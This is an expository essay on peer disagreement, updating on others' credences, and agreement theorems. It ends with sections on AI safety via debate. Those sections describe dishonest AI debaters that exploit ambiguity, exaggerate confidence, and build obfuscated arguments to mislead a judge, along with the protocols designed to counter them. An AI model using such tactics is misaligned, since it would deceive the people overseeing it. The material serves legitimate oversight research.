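King (2012), in *Disagreement*, argues that known peers are rare even if only arguments count as evidence. Two philosophers who specialise in the same problem have usually read much of the same literature, but not all of it. To become peers, they would have to read the same papers, attend the same conferences and check that each had understood the other. King imagines two people so scrupulous that they even spend the same number of hours thinking about free will, but he doubts that many real disputes are like this.

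If evidence also includes how things seem to people, the condition is harder to meet. Ann can tell Bob that a claim seems obviously true to her, and he can take her report into account, but hearing it does not make the claim seem true to him. When two people's intuitions conflict, each has good reason to think that their evidence differs. They may also be unable to report all their evidence, since people do not always know what it is. The most direct way to find out whether two people are equally good judges is to compare their track records, but King notes that these are often hard to get.

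Chicken-sexers, who tell male chicks from female ones at a glance, raise a further doubt. In the usual philosophical version of the story, they cannot explain how they do it. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, imagine two of them looking at the same chick. One is 70% sure it is male and the other 90%. Both have the same sensory information, but for all they know they are responding to different features of the bird. Easwaran and colleagues doubt that one can separate each opinion into evidence and a response to it. If one can't, it may be unclear what it would mean for the two to have the same evidence.

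King defends a strict standard for peers against the objection that small differences should not matter. In King's example, two detectives share every clue except one, which proves that the defendant is guilty. A relaxed standard would count them as peers, but the detective who has that clue has no reason to give way. The strict standard excludes this case, but it also excludes most of the disagreements that people care about.

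### Why private evidence may not help

Even if van Inwagen did have a private insight, Lewis could have claimed one too. Matheson makes this point in *Disagreement* with Feldman's example of two people looking across a university courtyard. One sees the dean there and the other sees nobody. Each has an experience that the other lacks, and each has equally good reason to trust their own eyes. In a similar example from Christensen, two people each conduct a poll, with equally large and representative samples, and get opposite results. In both examples, the two people have different but equally good evidence, so their positions are again symmetrical.

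On this reply, Ann should treat Bob's opinion as a sign of evidence she has not seen. Chen and Worsnip argue that a peer's disagreement can suggest that one has reasoned badly, and can also count directly against a claim, much as ordinary testimony does. Even if Ann is quite sure that she has assessed her own evidence correctly, Bob's opinion still gives her a reason to change her mind, because he may know something she does not. Chen and Worsnip think that philosophers who overlook this have found it too easy to resist moving towards a peer's view.

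There are two ways to challenge the symmetry between peers. In Feldman and Warfield's collection, Ralph Wedgwood argues that it is rational to have a basic trust in one's own moral intuitions that one cannot have in anyone else's, so each of two peers may rationally favour their own view. Bergmann (2009), in *Rational disagreement after full disclosure*, argues that two people can rationally continue to disagree after each has disclosed all the relevant evidence they can think of, even while accepting that the other may be rational too. He endorses this less wholeheartedly if rationality depends on more than how things seem to the person.

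Wedgwood's argument doesn't fit the dean or poll examples, since nobody thinks a poll is better because they conducted it themselves. It is more plausible for intuitions, which have no sample size to compare. But Ann still needs some estimate of how often intuitions like hers are right, and it is hard to see why that estimate shouldn't apply to Bob's too. This doesn't settle how far she should move toward Bob's view, which depends on how much of his evidence she already has.

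### Two reports of 0.7

Suppose Carol, Ann and Bob each start out thinking a claim is as likely to be true as false. Ann and Bob each see the result of a test that is right 70% of the time, whether the claim is true or false. Each then tells Carol that they give the claim probability 0.7.

If Ann and Bob saw the same result, Bob's report adds nothing to Ann's, and Carol should move to 0.7. If they saw the results of two tests whose errors are independent, the chance that both results favour the claim is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 if it is true and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 if it is false. Carol should then move to 0.49/0.58, or about 0.84. The reports are the same in both cases, so Carol cannot tell from them which figure is right.

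Suppose she initially thinks it equally likely that Ann and Bob saw one result or two. Her probability should then be slightly below the average of 0.7 and 0.84, which is about 0.77.

1. If Ann and Bob saw the same result, the chance that both would report 0.7 is 0.7 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false, or 0.5 overall.
2. If they saw separate results, the chance is 0.49 or 0.09, or 0.29 overall.
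3. Their agreement is therefore some evidence that they saw the same result. The odds are now 0.5 to 0.29, which makes this about 63% likely.
4. Carol's new probability for the claim is 0.63 × 0.7 + 0.37 × 0.84, or about 0.75.

| Carol's initial probability that Ann and Bob saw the same result | The same after both report 0.7 | Her new probability for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.84 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.82 |
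| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.70 |

Partial overlap is harder to handle because the answer depends on what the shared evidence supports as well as how much of it there is. Suppose Ann and Bob have some evidence in common and some of their own, and that the private parts are independent of each other and of the shared part, given whether the claim is true. Carol should multiply the odds that Ann and Bob report and divide by the odds that the shared evidence alone would support, to avoid counting that evidence twice. If both report a probability of 0.7, or odds of 7 to 3, and the shared evidence alone supports 0.6, the answer is about 0.78. If the shared evidence supports 0.9, the answer is about 0.38. In that case, Ann's and Bob's private evidence each lowered the probability from 0.9 to 0.7, and the two pieces of evidence together make the claim more likely false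 than true.

### The multiplicative rule

Easwaran and colleagues propose a general rule for people who know each other's probabilities but not the evidence behind them. If Ann gives a claim probability p and Bob gives it q, both should move to

pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)).

The rule is called Upco, for "updating on the credences of others", where a credence is the probability someone gives a claim. It multiplies Ann's odds by Bob's. Two friends who are each 60% sure that Montevideo is the capital of Uruguay should both become about 69% sure. If they averaged their opinions instead, as the equal weight view seems to require, they would stay at 60%.

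Easwaran and colleagues think that defenders of equal weight need not average, because equal weight requires only that the result not depend on who holds which opinion. Averaging and Upco both satisfy this. The usual examples don't show the difference between the two rules, because opinions like 0.8 and 0.2 lead to 0.5 under either. The order of conversations also matters less under Upco. Someone at 0.3 who averages first with a person at 0.5 and then with a person at 0.8 ends up at 0.6, but she ends up at 0.525 if she meets them in the reverse order. Upco gives about 0.63 in both orders.

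The simplest form of Upco is for people whose evidence is completely independent and who respond to it equally reliably. It gives the same answer as conditionalisation if Ann thinks the chance of Bob's reporting q is proportional to q when the claim is true and to 1 − q when it is false, possibly multiplied by a factor that is the same in both cases. A report of 0.5 then leaves her credence unchanged. Easwaran and colleagues present Upco as a shortcut, since only conditionalisation is right in every case. But to conditionalise, Ann needs a probability for everything the other people might think. With two yes-or-no claims and two peers whose credences are multiples of 0.1, she would have to consider over 300,000 possibilities, and she can hardly have opinions about all of these for people she has just met.

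Upco can fail badly when the starting odds are not even. Suppose one patient in ten has a certain disease, and two doctors with independent test results each give it probability 0.3. Upco lowers this to about 0.16, although both doctors found evidence for the disease. Each result raised the odds from 1:9 to 3:7, so the two together raise the probability to about 0.62. Easwaran and colleagues offer a more general version of the rule that allows a different neutral point, but using it requires knowing that point.

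The rule also counts opinions twice if people have already talked. Suppose Bob and Carol each start at 0.6, tell each other their opinions and move to 0.69. Ann, who is at 0.8, should move to 0.9 after hearing both. If she treats their new opinions as independent, she will move to 0.95, as if she had heard from four people at 0.6. A similar problem arises in groups whose members make the same mistakes, as language models often do.

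Two people's reasoning can be independent even when their evidence is the same. In an example from Christensen, a doctor works out a drug dose for her patient and is 97% sure of it, short of certain only because she sometimes miscalculates. A colleague works it out separately and is 96% sure of the same dose. The first doctor should become more confident, and Upco gives 99.8%, even if both worked from the same medical record. In Carol's case, shared evidence keeps the answer at 0.7 only because 0.7 measures how good the test is. If 0.7 had instead reflected the risk that Ann and Bob each made a slip in reasoning, a second opinion based on the same evidence would have raised it.

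Multiplying opinions is sometimes equivalent to sharing the evidence. According to *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024), when people have opinions about an objective chance, Upco in effect adds the other person's evidence to one's own. In the example of the coin of unknown bias, Ann saw HHHT and Bob saw HTTT, and both started with every bias equally likely. For a bias x towards heads, Ann's tosses make her opinion proportional to x³(1 − x) and Bob's make his proportional to x(1 − x)³. The product is x⁴(1 − x)⁴, which matches the opinion they would have after seeing all eight tosses. Ann and Bob don't have to describe their tosses, but each has to state a probability for every possible bias, not just for the next toss. If they had watched the same tosses, the product would count each toss twice.

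### Whether idealised cases apply to real disagreements

Feldman and Warfield expect the idealised case to be useful for a fairly large number of real cases. They are less sure about a weather forecaster who disagrees today with an equally good competitor who may have seen extra data. Carol faces the same problem, and Feldman and Warfield leave open whether the notion of a peer helps with it.

Matheson jokes that the only epistemic peer he has ever met is himself, but he defends the idealised cases because one can start from perfect symmetry and then adjust for each way a real case differs. Suppose Ann and Bob have the same evidence but assign a claim probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and Ann is certain that the evidence supports one of these figures. If she thinks each is equally likely to be correct, she should move to 0.5. If she has reason to think hers is 55% likely to be correct, she should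 move to 0.55 × 0.8 + 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.53, so a small advantage over Bob justifies only a small departure from the halfway point.

King thinks philosophers should instead study disagreements in which people know that their evidence and abilities differ, but it is unclear whose are better. Most real disagreements are like this. He suggests that a person's belief is not rational if they know that someone disagrees and have no reason to think themselves better placed to be right. This principle applies even to people who are not peers. King leaves open how often people lack such a reason, and whether the reason has to be independent of the matter in dispute.

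Matheson's method works well for differences in ability, where a slight advantage has a slight effect, but it is less reliable for differences in evidence. The table for Carol partly supports him, since a 10% chance that Ann and Bob saw separate results moves her only from 0.70 to 0.71. But King's detectives have evidence that differs by a single clue, and they should reach opposite verdicts. Ann can know that her case is close to the ideal one only if she knows that nothing Bob has seen is decisive, and she can't judge this from how much evidence they share.

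## Whether agreement means that the evidence has been pooled

Two people can agree completely and still miss what they could have inferred from their combined evidence. Suppose Ann and Bob each toss a fair coin in private and want to know whether the two coins landed differently. Whichever side Ann sees, Bob's coin is equally likely to match hers or not, so she gives "different" a probability of 1/2, and so does he. Both would give 1/2 however the coins landed, so their opinions are common knowledge and equal, as Aumann's theorem requires. Yet if Ann and Bob told each other what they had seen, they would know the answer. Kong and Schoenebeck (2022), in *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets*, call this a false consensus.

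Further talk doesn't help if Ann and Bob exchange only opinions. Ann says "1/2" whether her coin lands heads or tails, so Bob can't rule anything out. Her coin matters only in combination with his, but her opinion is based on her coin alone. Similarly, in the earlier example with nine cups, Ann and Bob agreed on 1/3, although they could have located the coin by combining her row with his column.

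A small bias in Bob's coin upsets the exact balance. If it lands heads 51% of the time, Ann says "0.49" when she has heads and "0.51" when she has tails, so Bob can work out which side she saw and then knows the answer. But if Ann rounds her opinion to the nearest tenth, she says "0.5" either way and the false consensus returns.

Even people with a good record of calibration can agree without having pooled their evidence. Collina and colleagues prove that calibrated parties soon agree, but two people who say "1/2" about fair coins every day are already calibrated and in agreement.

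### Substitutes and complements

One can measure the value of a piece of evidence by how much it reduces the average squared error of someone's opinion. A person who gives an event probability 1/2 has a squared error of 1/4 whether or not it happens. The table compares the coins with tests that are right 70% of the time, like those in the example with Carol.

| Evidence | Worth of Ann's evidence to someone who knows nothing else | Worth to someone who knows Bob's evidence |
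|---|---|---|
| Two coins, when the question is whether they differ | 0 | 0.25 |
| Two tests with independent errors | 0.04 | 0.029 |
| A single test result that both saw | 0.04 | 0 |

Ann's and Bob's pieces of evidence are complements if each is worth more to someone who already knows the other piece, as with the coins, and substitutes if neither is, as with the tests.

Kong and Schoenebeck prove that agreement pools the evidence if each person's evidence is independent of the others' given the answer, as with two tests whose errors are independent. They measure the worth of evidence in bits, by how much it would reduce uncertainty about the answer for someone who has heard the whole conversation. Under this condition, several people's combined evidence is never worth more than the sum of what each person's evidence is worth separately. When n people nearly agree, each person's evidence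 is worth at most some small ε to such a listener, so their combined evidence is worth at most nε. This step fails for the coins, because the two pieces of evidence are worth nothing separately but one bit together.

### Why agreement between substitutes is accurate

Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021) prove a similar result in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, using a condition on squared error. Suppose the rows of a table are Ann's possible evidence and the columns are Bob's. If someone learns only that Ann's evidence is in a set S and Bob's is in a set T, the remaining possibilities form a rectangle S × T. The condition, called rectangle substitutes, is that Ann's and Bob's evidence are substitutes within every such rectangle.

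It isn't enough for the agents' evidence to be substitutes over the table as a whole. Suppose Ann and Bob both read a file that answers their question in 80% of cases, with "yes" and "no" equally likely. In the other 20%, the answer is "yes" if their private coins differ and "no" if they match. Ann's evidence, which is the file and her coin, is worth 0.2 on its own but only 0.05 to someone who knows Bob's, so overall they have substitutes. But when the file has no answer, each has only one coin to go on, and both give "yes" a probability of 1/2, even though the two coins together would settle the question.

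Let a and b be Ann's and Bob's opinions at the end of a conversation, and suppose the average of (a − b)²/4 is at most ε. If rectangle substitutes holds, the average squared distance between either opinion and the one they would reach by pooling their evidence is at most 10ε^(1/3). This bound holds whatever protocol they followed.

1. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into short intervals. Since the two opinions are usually close, one can place the boundaries so that both usually fall into the same interval.
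2. Bob can therefore usually guess which interval Ann's opinion is in, so being told would hardly change his mind.
3. Now suppose Bob knows the interval and then learns all of Ann's evidence. By rectangle substitutes, this is worth no more to him than to an onlooker who knows only the interval and what Ann and Bob have said.
4. The onlooker's opinion was already in that interval, and so is the opinion he adopts on learning Ann's evidence. It moves by no more than the interval's width, so the evidence is worth little to him, and hence to Bob.
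5. Bob's opinion was therefore already close to the pooled one.

With the coins, step 3 fails. Ann's coin tells the onlooker nothing, but it tells Bob the answer.

The cube root makes the guarantee weak unless agreement is very close. To ensure a typical (root-mean-square) error of at most 0.1, Ann's and Bob's opinions must typically be within about 0.00006 of each other. If the typical gap is above 0.063, the bound exceeds 1 and so excludes nothing. These figures are for the worst case. Exact agreement guarantees that the evidence is fully pooled.

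Frongillo and colleagues also cover evidence that nearly satisfies the condition. If it falls short by at most δ, averaged over any division of the table into rectangles, the bound rises by δ. In the example with the file, δ is 0.05, which equals the average squared error that remains after Ann and Bob agree.

Agents whose evidence is substitutable also stay in agreement, at least approximately. Once both opinions are close to the pooled opinion, further conversation cannot on average move them far from it or from each other.

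Squared error is a poor measure of agreement about rare disasters. If Ann gives a catastrophe a probability of one in ten billion and Bob gives it one in a hundred, their squared difference is tiny, but Bob thinks the catastrophe is a hundred million times as likely as Ann does. Frongillo and colleagues therefore extend the theorem to other measures, including an information-based one under which such a gap is large. The evidence must then be substitutes under that measure too.

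### Matching the best joint rule

*Collaborative Prediction* uses a weaker standard than the perfect pooled opinion. Ann and Bob choose a class of joint rules that use both people's evidence, such as all weighted sums of their measurements with limited weights. They want their final predictions to have no more squared error than the best rule in this class. Each also has a class of rules that use only their own evidence.

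The weak-learning condition links these classes. Suppose some joint rule beats the best constant prediction by γ in average squared error. The condition requires that some rule using only Ann's evidence, or only Bob's, also beat that constant prediction by at least w(γ), a positive amount that may be much smaller than γ. This must hold for every distribution of evidence and outcomes.

Weighted sums meet the condition because a joint sum is Ann's part plus Bob's part, and if the total is correlated with the outcome, at least one part must be too. That part alone may help much less than the total does, so w(γ) is only of order γ². A class that includes the rule "predict 1 if the coins differ, and 0 otherwise" fails the condition, because this rule makes no errors while no rule based on one coin can beat a constant prediction of 1/2.

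Ann and Bob must also use their own evidence well. Over all the days on which Ann predicts v just after Bob has said v′, no rule in her class may have a lower total squared error than her prediction. Bob must meet the same requirement. It is stronger than conversation calibration, which in effect compares each prediction only with constant ones.

1. If the conversation is long enough, there is a round in which neither Ann's rules nor Bob's can noticeably improve on the predictions, even when one considers the days with each prediction separately.
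2. Suppose a joint rule had a clearly lower error than these predictions. It would then have to beat some prediction v on the days when that was the prediction.
3. By the weak-learning condition, a rule based on one person's evidence would also beat v on those days, which contradicts step 1.
4. Later rounds only lower the squared error, so the final predictions also match the best joint rule, apart from an average error that vanishes over many days.

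The result also applies to a single conversation between two Bayesians with a correct common prior. For any such prior, their expected squared error after K rounds exceeds that of the best weighted sum by at most order K^(−1/6). Halving this bound takes 64 times as many rounds.

This approach can succeed even with complements. Suppose Bob weighs a parcel on a scale with a large random error, while Ann knows the error but nothing about the parcel. Her evidence is useless alone, but subtracting the error from his reading gives the exact weight. No formula applied to their opening estimates could do this, because Ann's estimate is the same whatever the error. But Bob's reading is informative on its own, so he can announce an estimate based on it, which Ann can then improve using the error. In the example of the two coins, neither person's evidence is informative on its own. The guarantee for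 weighted sums still holds there but is trivial, because the best weighted sum of the two coins also always predicts 1/2.

*Collaborative Prediction* shows that this kind of argument needs the weak-learning condition. Whenever the classes do not satisfy it, a joint rule can improve on some predictions that neither person's rules can improve on.

### Simple problems that agreement handles badly

In August 2026, *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* compared agreement with every other way of communicating. In its model, Ann and Bob each make a private observation and exchange messages. Carol, who sees only their messages, then chooses an action, and all three get the same reward. The communication complexity C of such a problem is the fewest bits with which a protocol can achieve the best possible expected reward.

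In one family of problems, Ann and Bob each receive a random whole number from 0 to ℓ − 1, and Carol must name the remainder when their sum is divided by ℓ. When ℓ is 2, this is the problem with the two coins. Ann's number leaves all answers equally likely, so a tiny bonus for being right when the answer is 0 leads her to recommend 0 every time, and Bob does the same. They agree immediately and permanently, but are right only one time in ℓ. If ℓ is 1,024, they are almost always wrong, although Carol could always have worked out the answer if each had sent her their number, which takes only ten bits.

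If rewards are never negative and the agreement is lasting, agreement guarantees at least 2^(−C/2) of the best possible reward, and in the worst case it yields only that much. This share falls exponentially as C grows. When C is 2, for example, it is half. The guaranteed share also shrinks as the same information is spread over more people.

Lasting agreement can also take a very long time, even in a problem that can be solved with only two bits of communication. Ann and Bob each receive a number from 1 to k. The numbers are either equal or differ by 1, and Carol must say which. Each equal pair is 1.5 times as likely as each unequal pair.

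1. Suppose Ann's number is not at either end of the range. One equal pair and two unequal pairs are possible, so "equal" has probability 1.5/3.5, or about 0.43, and she recommends "different".
2. If her number is 1 or k, only one unequal pair is possible. "Equal" then has probability 1.5/2.5, or 0.6, and she recommends "equal".
3. Bob reasons in the same way. If both say "different", all they learn is that neither number is at an end. The same problem remains with a range that is shorter by one number at each end.
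4. This continues until one of them has a number at the end of the remaining range.

If k is a million, this takes about 250,000 rounds on average. Ann and Bob could settle the question in two bits by each saying whether their number is odd or even. They agree on "different" until the last round, and their recommendations don't show that this agreement may not last.

The weak-learning condition excludes such cases. Under it, each round of recommendations raises the expected reward by at least w(γ) as long as that reward is at least γ below its maximum of 1, so there can be at most about (1 − γ)/w(γ) such rounds. With m actions, each round takes about 2 log₂ m bits, so a short protocol for reaching 1 − γ must exist. The same paper argues that rectangle substitutes also implies low complexity. Low complexity implies neither condition, since the coin problem needs only two bits and satisfies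 neither.

### Announcing evidence in place of opinions

In the paper's alternative, Ann and Bob describe their evidence in broad categories. An algorithm first chooses a few sets of possible observations for each of them. Ann and Bob each say which of their own sets contain what they saw, and Carol picks the best action given these answers. A suitable set for each person would be "heads" in the coin problem and "even" in the number problem.

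The algorithm chooses the sets so that replacing each observation by its category hardly changes the average reward of any action over any rectangle of observations. Any short protocol then works almost as well with the categories as with the full observations. Since Carol learns the categories completely, she does at least as well as that protocol would with the categories. Coming within δ of the best reward takes on the order of 2^C × min(m, 2^C)/δ² bits, however many observations are possible.

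If C and m are both 2 and δ is 0.1, the formula gives 800 bits, multiplied by an unspecified constant. A number up to a million takes only 20 bits, so Ann and Bob could send each other their numbers in full. The guarantee is therefore useful mainly when the observations are much larger. The exponential growth in C is probably unavoidable. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, any efficient method that always leads to perfect decisions must sometimes use a number of bits that grows in proportion to 2^C.

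The method also relies on strong assumptions. Everyone must want the same outcome, and the algorithm needs the joint distribution of Ann's and Bob's observations. The algorithm's running time is polynomial in the number of possible observations, which can be enormous.

### What the conversation cannot reveal

Whether evidence consists of substitutes depends on how Ann's combines with Bob's, which neither can tell from their own evidence. Suppose the answer depends on a third coin that nobody sees, rather than on their coins. Ann and Bob again say "1/2" every day, and the answer is again "yes" half the time. A complete record of their announcements and the outcomes would look just like the one from the original problem. Yet pooling their evidence would settle the original question and would give no information about this one.

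Aumann's method of adding states doesn't solve this. If Ann and Bob are unsure which of the two problems they face, each state can specify which one it is, but they will still say "1/2" in every state.

Someone who knew the joint distribution could check directly for rectangle substitutes, but even with only ten possible observations per agent, they would have over a million rectangles to compare. Agents who are uncertain about each other's information structure don't know that distribution. Even if they share a prior over what they are uncertain about, they would learn from the check only what that prior implies.

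Ann and Bob can learn more by disclosing some old evidence. If they reveal their coins for the past ten days and the answer was "yes" exactly when the coins differed, the chance of such a match by coincidence is 1 in 1,024. More complicated evidence would allow many more combinations, so they would need more days to rule out chance. This works only if they can share the evidence. Van Inwagen could not put his supposed insight about free will into words, and a hospital may not be allowed to share its patients' records.

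*Collaborative Prediction* is meant for parties who cannot share their evidence in this way. Its guarantee for weighted sums holds for every distribution, so the parties do not need to know how their evidence combines. But without pooling at least some of their evidence, they cannot find out how much they could have improved on the best weighted sum.

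## Debate between AI systems before a judge

The guarantees for agreement protocols assume that Ann and Bob report their opinions honestly, but debate does not rely on this assumption. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, who usually knows less than either of them, picks the winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check directly.

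Both debaters see the question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge picks a winner. Training rewards each debater for winning, and one debater's gain is the other's loss. After training, developers can use the opening answer without running the debate.

Suppose two AI systems debate where a traveller should go on holiday. The first says Alaska, and the second says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second answers that an express service takes only two weeks. This continues until one debater has no reply that could change the judge's mind. The judge hears only one line of argument, but if each debater always picks its strongest reply, that line is evidence of how the others would have gone.

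In Aumann's setting, Bob learns from Ann's announcement because he knows how she forms her opinions. A judge can't learn from a debater's statement in this way, since the debater might say the same thing if it believed the opposite. The judge must instead rely on each debater to expose the other's lies before the debate ends, and must be able to check the final statement. The judge therefore doesn't need to know the debaters' priors or information structures, and the debaters don't have to agree.

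Debate restricts private evidence more than Aumann's theorem does, because a debater has to be able to show its evidence to the judge. Irving and colleagues point out that debating how a coin landed is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin.

### How a weak judge can settle hard questions

Irving and colleagues' central claim is that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They show how this can hold when the judge is a simple algorithm, but whether it holds for human judges is an empirical question.

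One example is counting primes. Suppose a dishonest debater says there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six. It must then say how many lie in each half of the range, and its two numbers must add up to seven.

1. It says that there are four primes from 1 to 8, which is true, and three from 9 to 16, which is false. The honest debater points to the second half.
2. The dishonest debater says that there is one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16. The honest debater again points to the second half.
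3. The dishonest debater says that there is one prime from 13 to 14 and one from 15 to 16. The honest debater points to the last pair.
4. The dishonest debater now has to say that either 15 or 16 is prime. The judge checks that number and finds that it is not.

The judge has added a few numbers and tested one for primality. For a range of 2ⁿ numbers, n such divisions are enough.

The general result concerns judges that run in polynomial time, meaning that their number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. On its own, such a judge can answer the questions in the class P. If a single system offers a proof for the judge to check, they can settle the questions in NP. If the two systems debate instead, and the number of turns may grow polynomially, perfect play settles every question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount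 of memory, however long it takes. The proof is short, because one can rewrite any such question in the form "is there a statement such that, for every reply, there is a further statement, and so on, that makes the judge say yes?" The answer is yes exactly when the first debater can always win.

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment on images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only the few pixels the debaters selected. Debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but could not lie about what a pixel showed.

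The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. In the prime example, the honest debater needs to know which half of each range contains the lie, but not what its opponent believes.

### Questioning a saved copy

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) tested debate on physics problems with human debaters and judges. They found that dishonest debaters could make an ambiguous statement early on and later choose whichever meaning suited them. Their remedy, cross-examination, saves a copy of an AI debater when it makes a statement so that the opponent can question the copy later. The copy has not seen the rest of the debate, so it can't choose a meaning to suit what came afterward. A dishonest debater must therefore settle every detail of its argument in advance or risk contradicting itself in front of the judge.

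Cross-examination lets the judge find out what a statement meant without access to the debater's internal state. Human debaters can't be copied, so in the experiments a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate could answer instead. In theory, cross-examination extends the 2018 result from PSPACE to the larger class NEXP, again for debaters with unlimited computing power.

Barnes and Christiano also had to stop debaters from exaggerating their confidence. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. An honest debater says 98% and a dishonest one says 99.99%. If whoever gave the actual outcome the higher probability wins, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. They therefore score debaters by how much evidence the outcome provides for one over the other, which can be measured by the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the debaters gave that outcome. The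 exaggerator then gains 0.02 when the claim is true but loses 5.3 when it is false, an average loss of about 0.09. This rule rewards honest probabilities even though the debaters are still competing.

### A flaw that neither debater can find

Barnes and Christiano could not fix another problem, which they call obfuscated arguments. These are long arguments with a flaw that both debaters know exists but neither can find.

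Suppose N is the product of two very large primes. A quick test shows that N is not prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater claims that N is prime. It divides the numbers from 2 to the square root of N into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. The honest debater has run the test, so it knows that exactly one of these ten claims is false. Suppose that, as far as either debater can tell, each range is equally likely to contain the factor. If the honest debater challenges one at random, it will be wrong nine times out of ten. If the dishonest debater then divides the selected range into ten again, and repeats this once more, the honest debater's chance of choosing the range with the factor all three times is 1 in 1,000.

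Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular trick would fool a judge, who could learn that factoring is much harder than testing for primality. But they constructed similar arguments, apparently indistinguishable from honest ones, for all the physics questions they studied. A dishonest debater can defend any false claim F by choosing a claim A that neither debater can settle, then asserting "A" and "if A, then F". If A is true, the second assertion is false, and if A is false, the first one is. The debater can defend each assertion in the same way with further unsettled claims, which produces four assertions, exactly one of which is false. The debater can repeat this until the chance that any particular assertion is false is as small as it likes.

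One debater may tell the judge that a long argument is sound, while the other says that it contains a mistake but can't say where. A dishonest debater can raise the same objection to a long, correct argument. The judge could tell these cases apart by knowing that the objecting debater would have found any mistake in the argument, but the debater may be unable to demonstrate this ability.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that if debaters have limited computing power, a judge can trust only conclusions whose supporting argument the debaters could check with that power. This excludes much of what experts know. An expert's confidence may come from long experience that, like van Inwagen's supposed insight about free will, she cannot turn into steps a layperson could follow.

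### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives protocols in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even if its opponent uses exponentially many. It also extends debate to systems that behave randomly, which the 2018 method for simulating a system step by step could not handle.

These protocols avoid obfuscation by requiring debaters to write out the full argument in steps that a human could judge. The opponent can then find a mistake by checking every step, and the judge needs to examine only the disputed step. Because the whole argument is public, neither has to know how its author arrived at it or what else the author could have proved.

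As *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains, such an argument may be far too long for an AI system to write in a form that a human could judge, even if the system's own calculation is short. A programmer, for example, would have to document every part of a large program well enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies similar protocols with a single system and no opponent.

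### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) again divides a claim into parts, but no longer requires the honest side to locate the flaw. One debater, the prover, answers a question and defends the answer. The other, the estimator, only assigns probabilities. The prover must then show that a particular probability is wrong.

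The protocol sets r = 1/ρ, where ρ is a number explained below. The prover divides a claim d times, into q parts each time.

1. The prover answers yes or no, and the estimator states its probability for "yes". The prover's average opening reward is r^(d+1) times the probability that the estimator gave to the prover's answer.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's latest probability p is too low, too high or about right. Let a be 1, −1 or 0 accordingly.
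3. The prover divides the current claim into q subclaims, and a fixed rule determines whether the claim is true from the answers to the subclaims.
4. The estimator states a joint probability distribution over those answers.
5. The protocol draws one set of answers from this distribution and applies the rule, which gives 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if it comes out false. The prover receives r^k × a × (result − p), where k is the number of rounds still to come.
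6. The prover selects one subclaim. The estimator's probability for it becomes the new p, and the debate returns to step 2.
7. In the last round, nobody divides the claim further. Human judgement of the evidence for it gives 1 or 0, and the prover receives a × (judgement − p).

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. In the last round, the evidence comes from rerunning the prover without showing it the debate, which is similar to using saved copies in cross-examination.

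Suppose the prover claims that N is prime and supports this with the ten ranges, and that a human can check any one range but not all ten. The estimator has run the primality test, so it gives "prime" probability 0, and the prover gets no opening reward. The estimator then predicts that exactly one range contains a factor, with all ten equally likely. Every draw from this distribution makes N composite, which is consistent with the opening probability of 0, so step 5 also gives no reward.

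The estimator gives each claim of the form "no factor in this range" a probability of 0.9. If the prover selects a range and says that 0.9 is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the rest of the time, so it gains nothing on average. It does no better by saying that 0.9 is too high. The estimator therefore avoids losing without knowing where the flaw is. However, it must state a joint distribution, because if it treated the ten claims as independent, all of them would be true about 35% of the time. The prover could then profit by saying that the opening 0 was too low.

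The prover would gain 0.9 if it secretly knew which range contained the factor. To prevent this, the estimator can use the prover's strategy in its calculations under the guarantee. The estimator therefore does not need to know where the flaw is, because it has access to the prover's abilities.

### The stability condition and the guarantee

The prover must also be able to win when it is right. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each answer to a subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε.

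For example, suppose a claim says that most of twelve studies found a drug effective, and eight did. The claim becomes false only if at least two of those eight are wrong. If two of them chosen at random are wrong, each of the eight has a 1/4 chance of being wrong and the conclusion always changes, so ρ is 4. In an argument that needs all ten of its steps, a mistake in any one step changes the conclusion, so ρ is 10.

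Suppose a dishonest estimator assigns probability 0 to the true claim about the drug. The prover says this is too low. If the estimator then describes the studies correctly, the prover gains 1/4 for the inconsistency. If it stays consistent with its opening 0, stability implies that its probability for at least one study is off by 1/4 or more. The prover selects that study and gains at least 1/4 when the human checks it. By contrast, an estimator can deny the conclusion of a correct ten-step argument while being off by only 0.1 on each step, exactly as it did when the argument about N was wrong.

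Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees.

- Completeness: if a prover can answer the original question and every subclaim correctly and its argument is ρ-stable, each on all but a share γ of questions, some prover strategy earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average with probability at least 1 − 2γ, however much computing power the estimator has.
- Soundness: for every prover strategy, some estimator limits its average payoff to the share of questions it answers correctly, multiplied by 1/ρ^(d+1), plus a small error η. This holds even if the prover's arguments are obfuscated or unstable.

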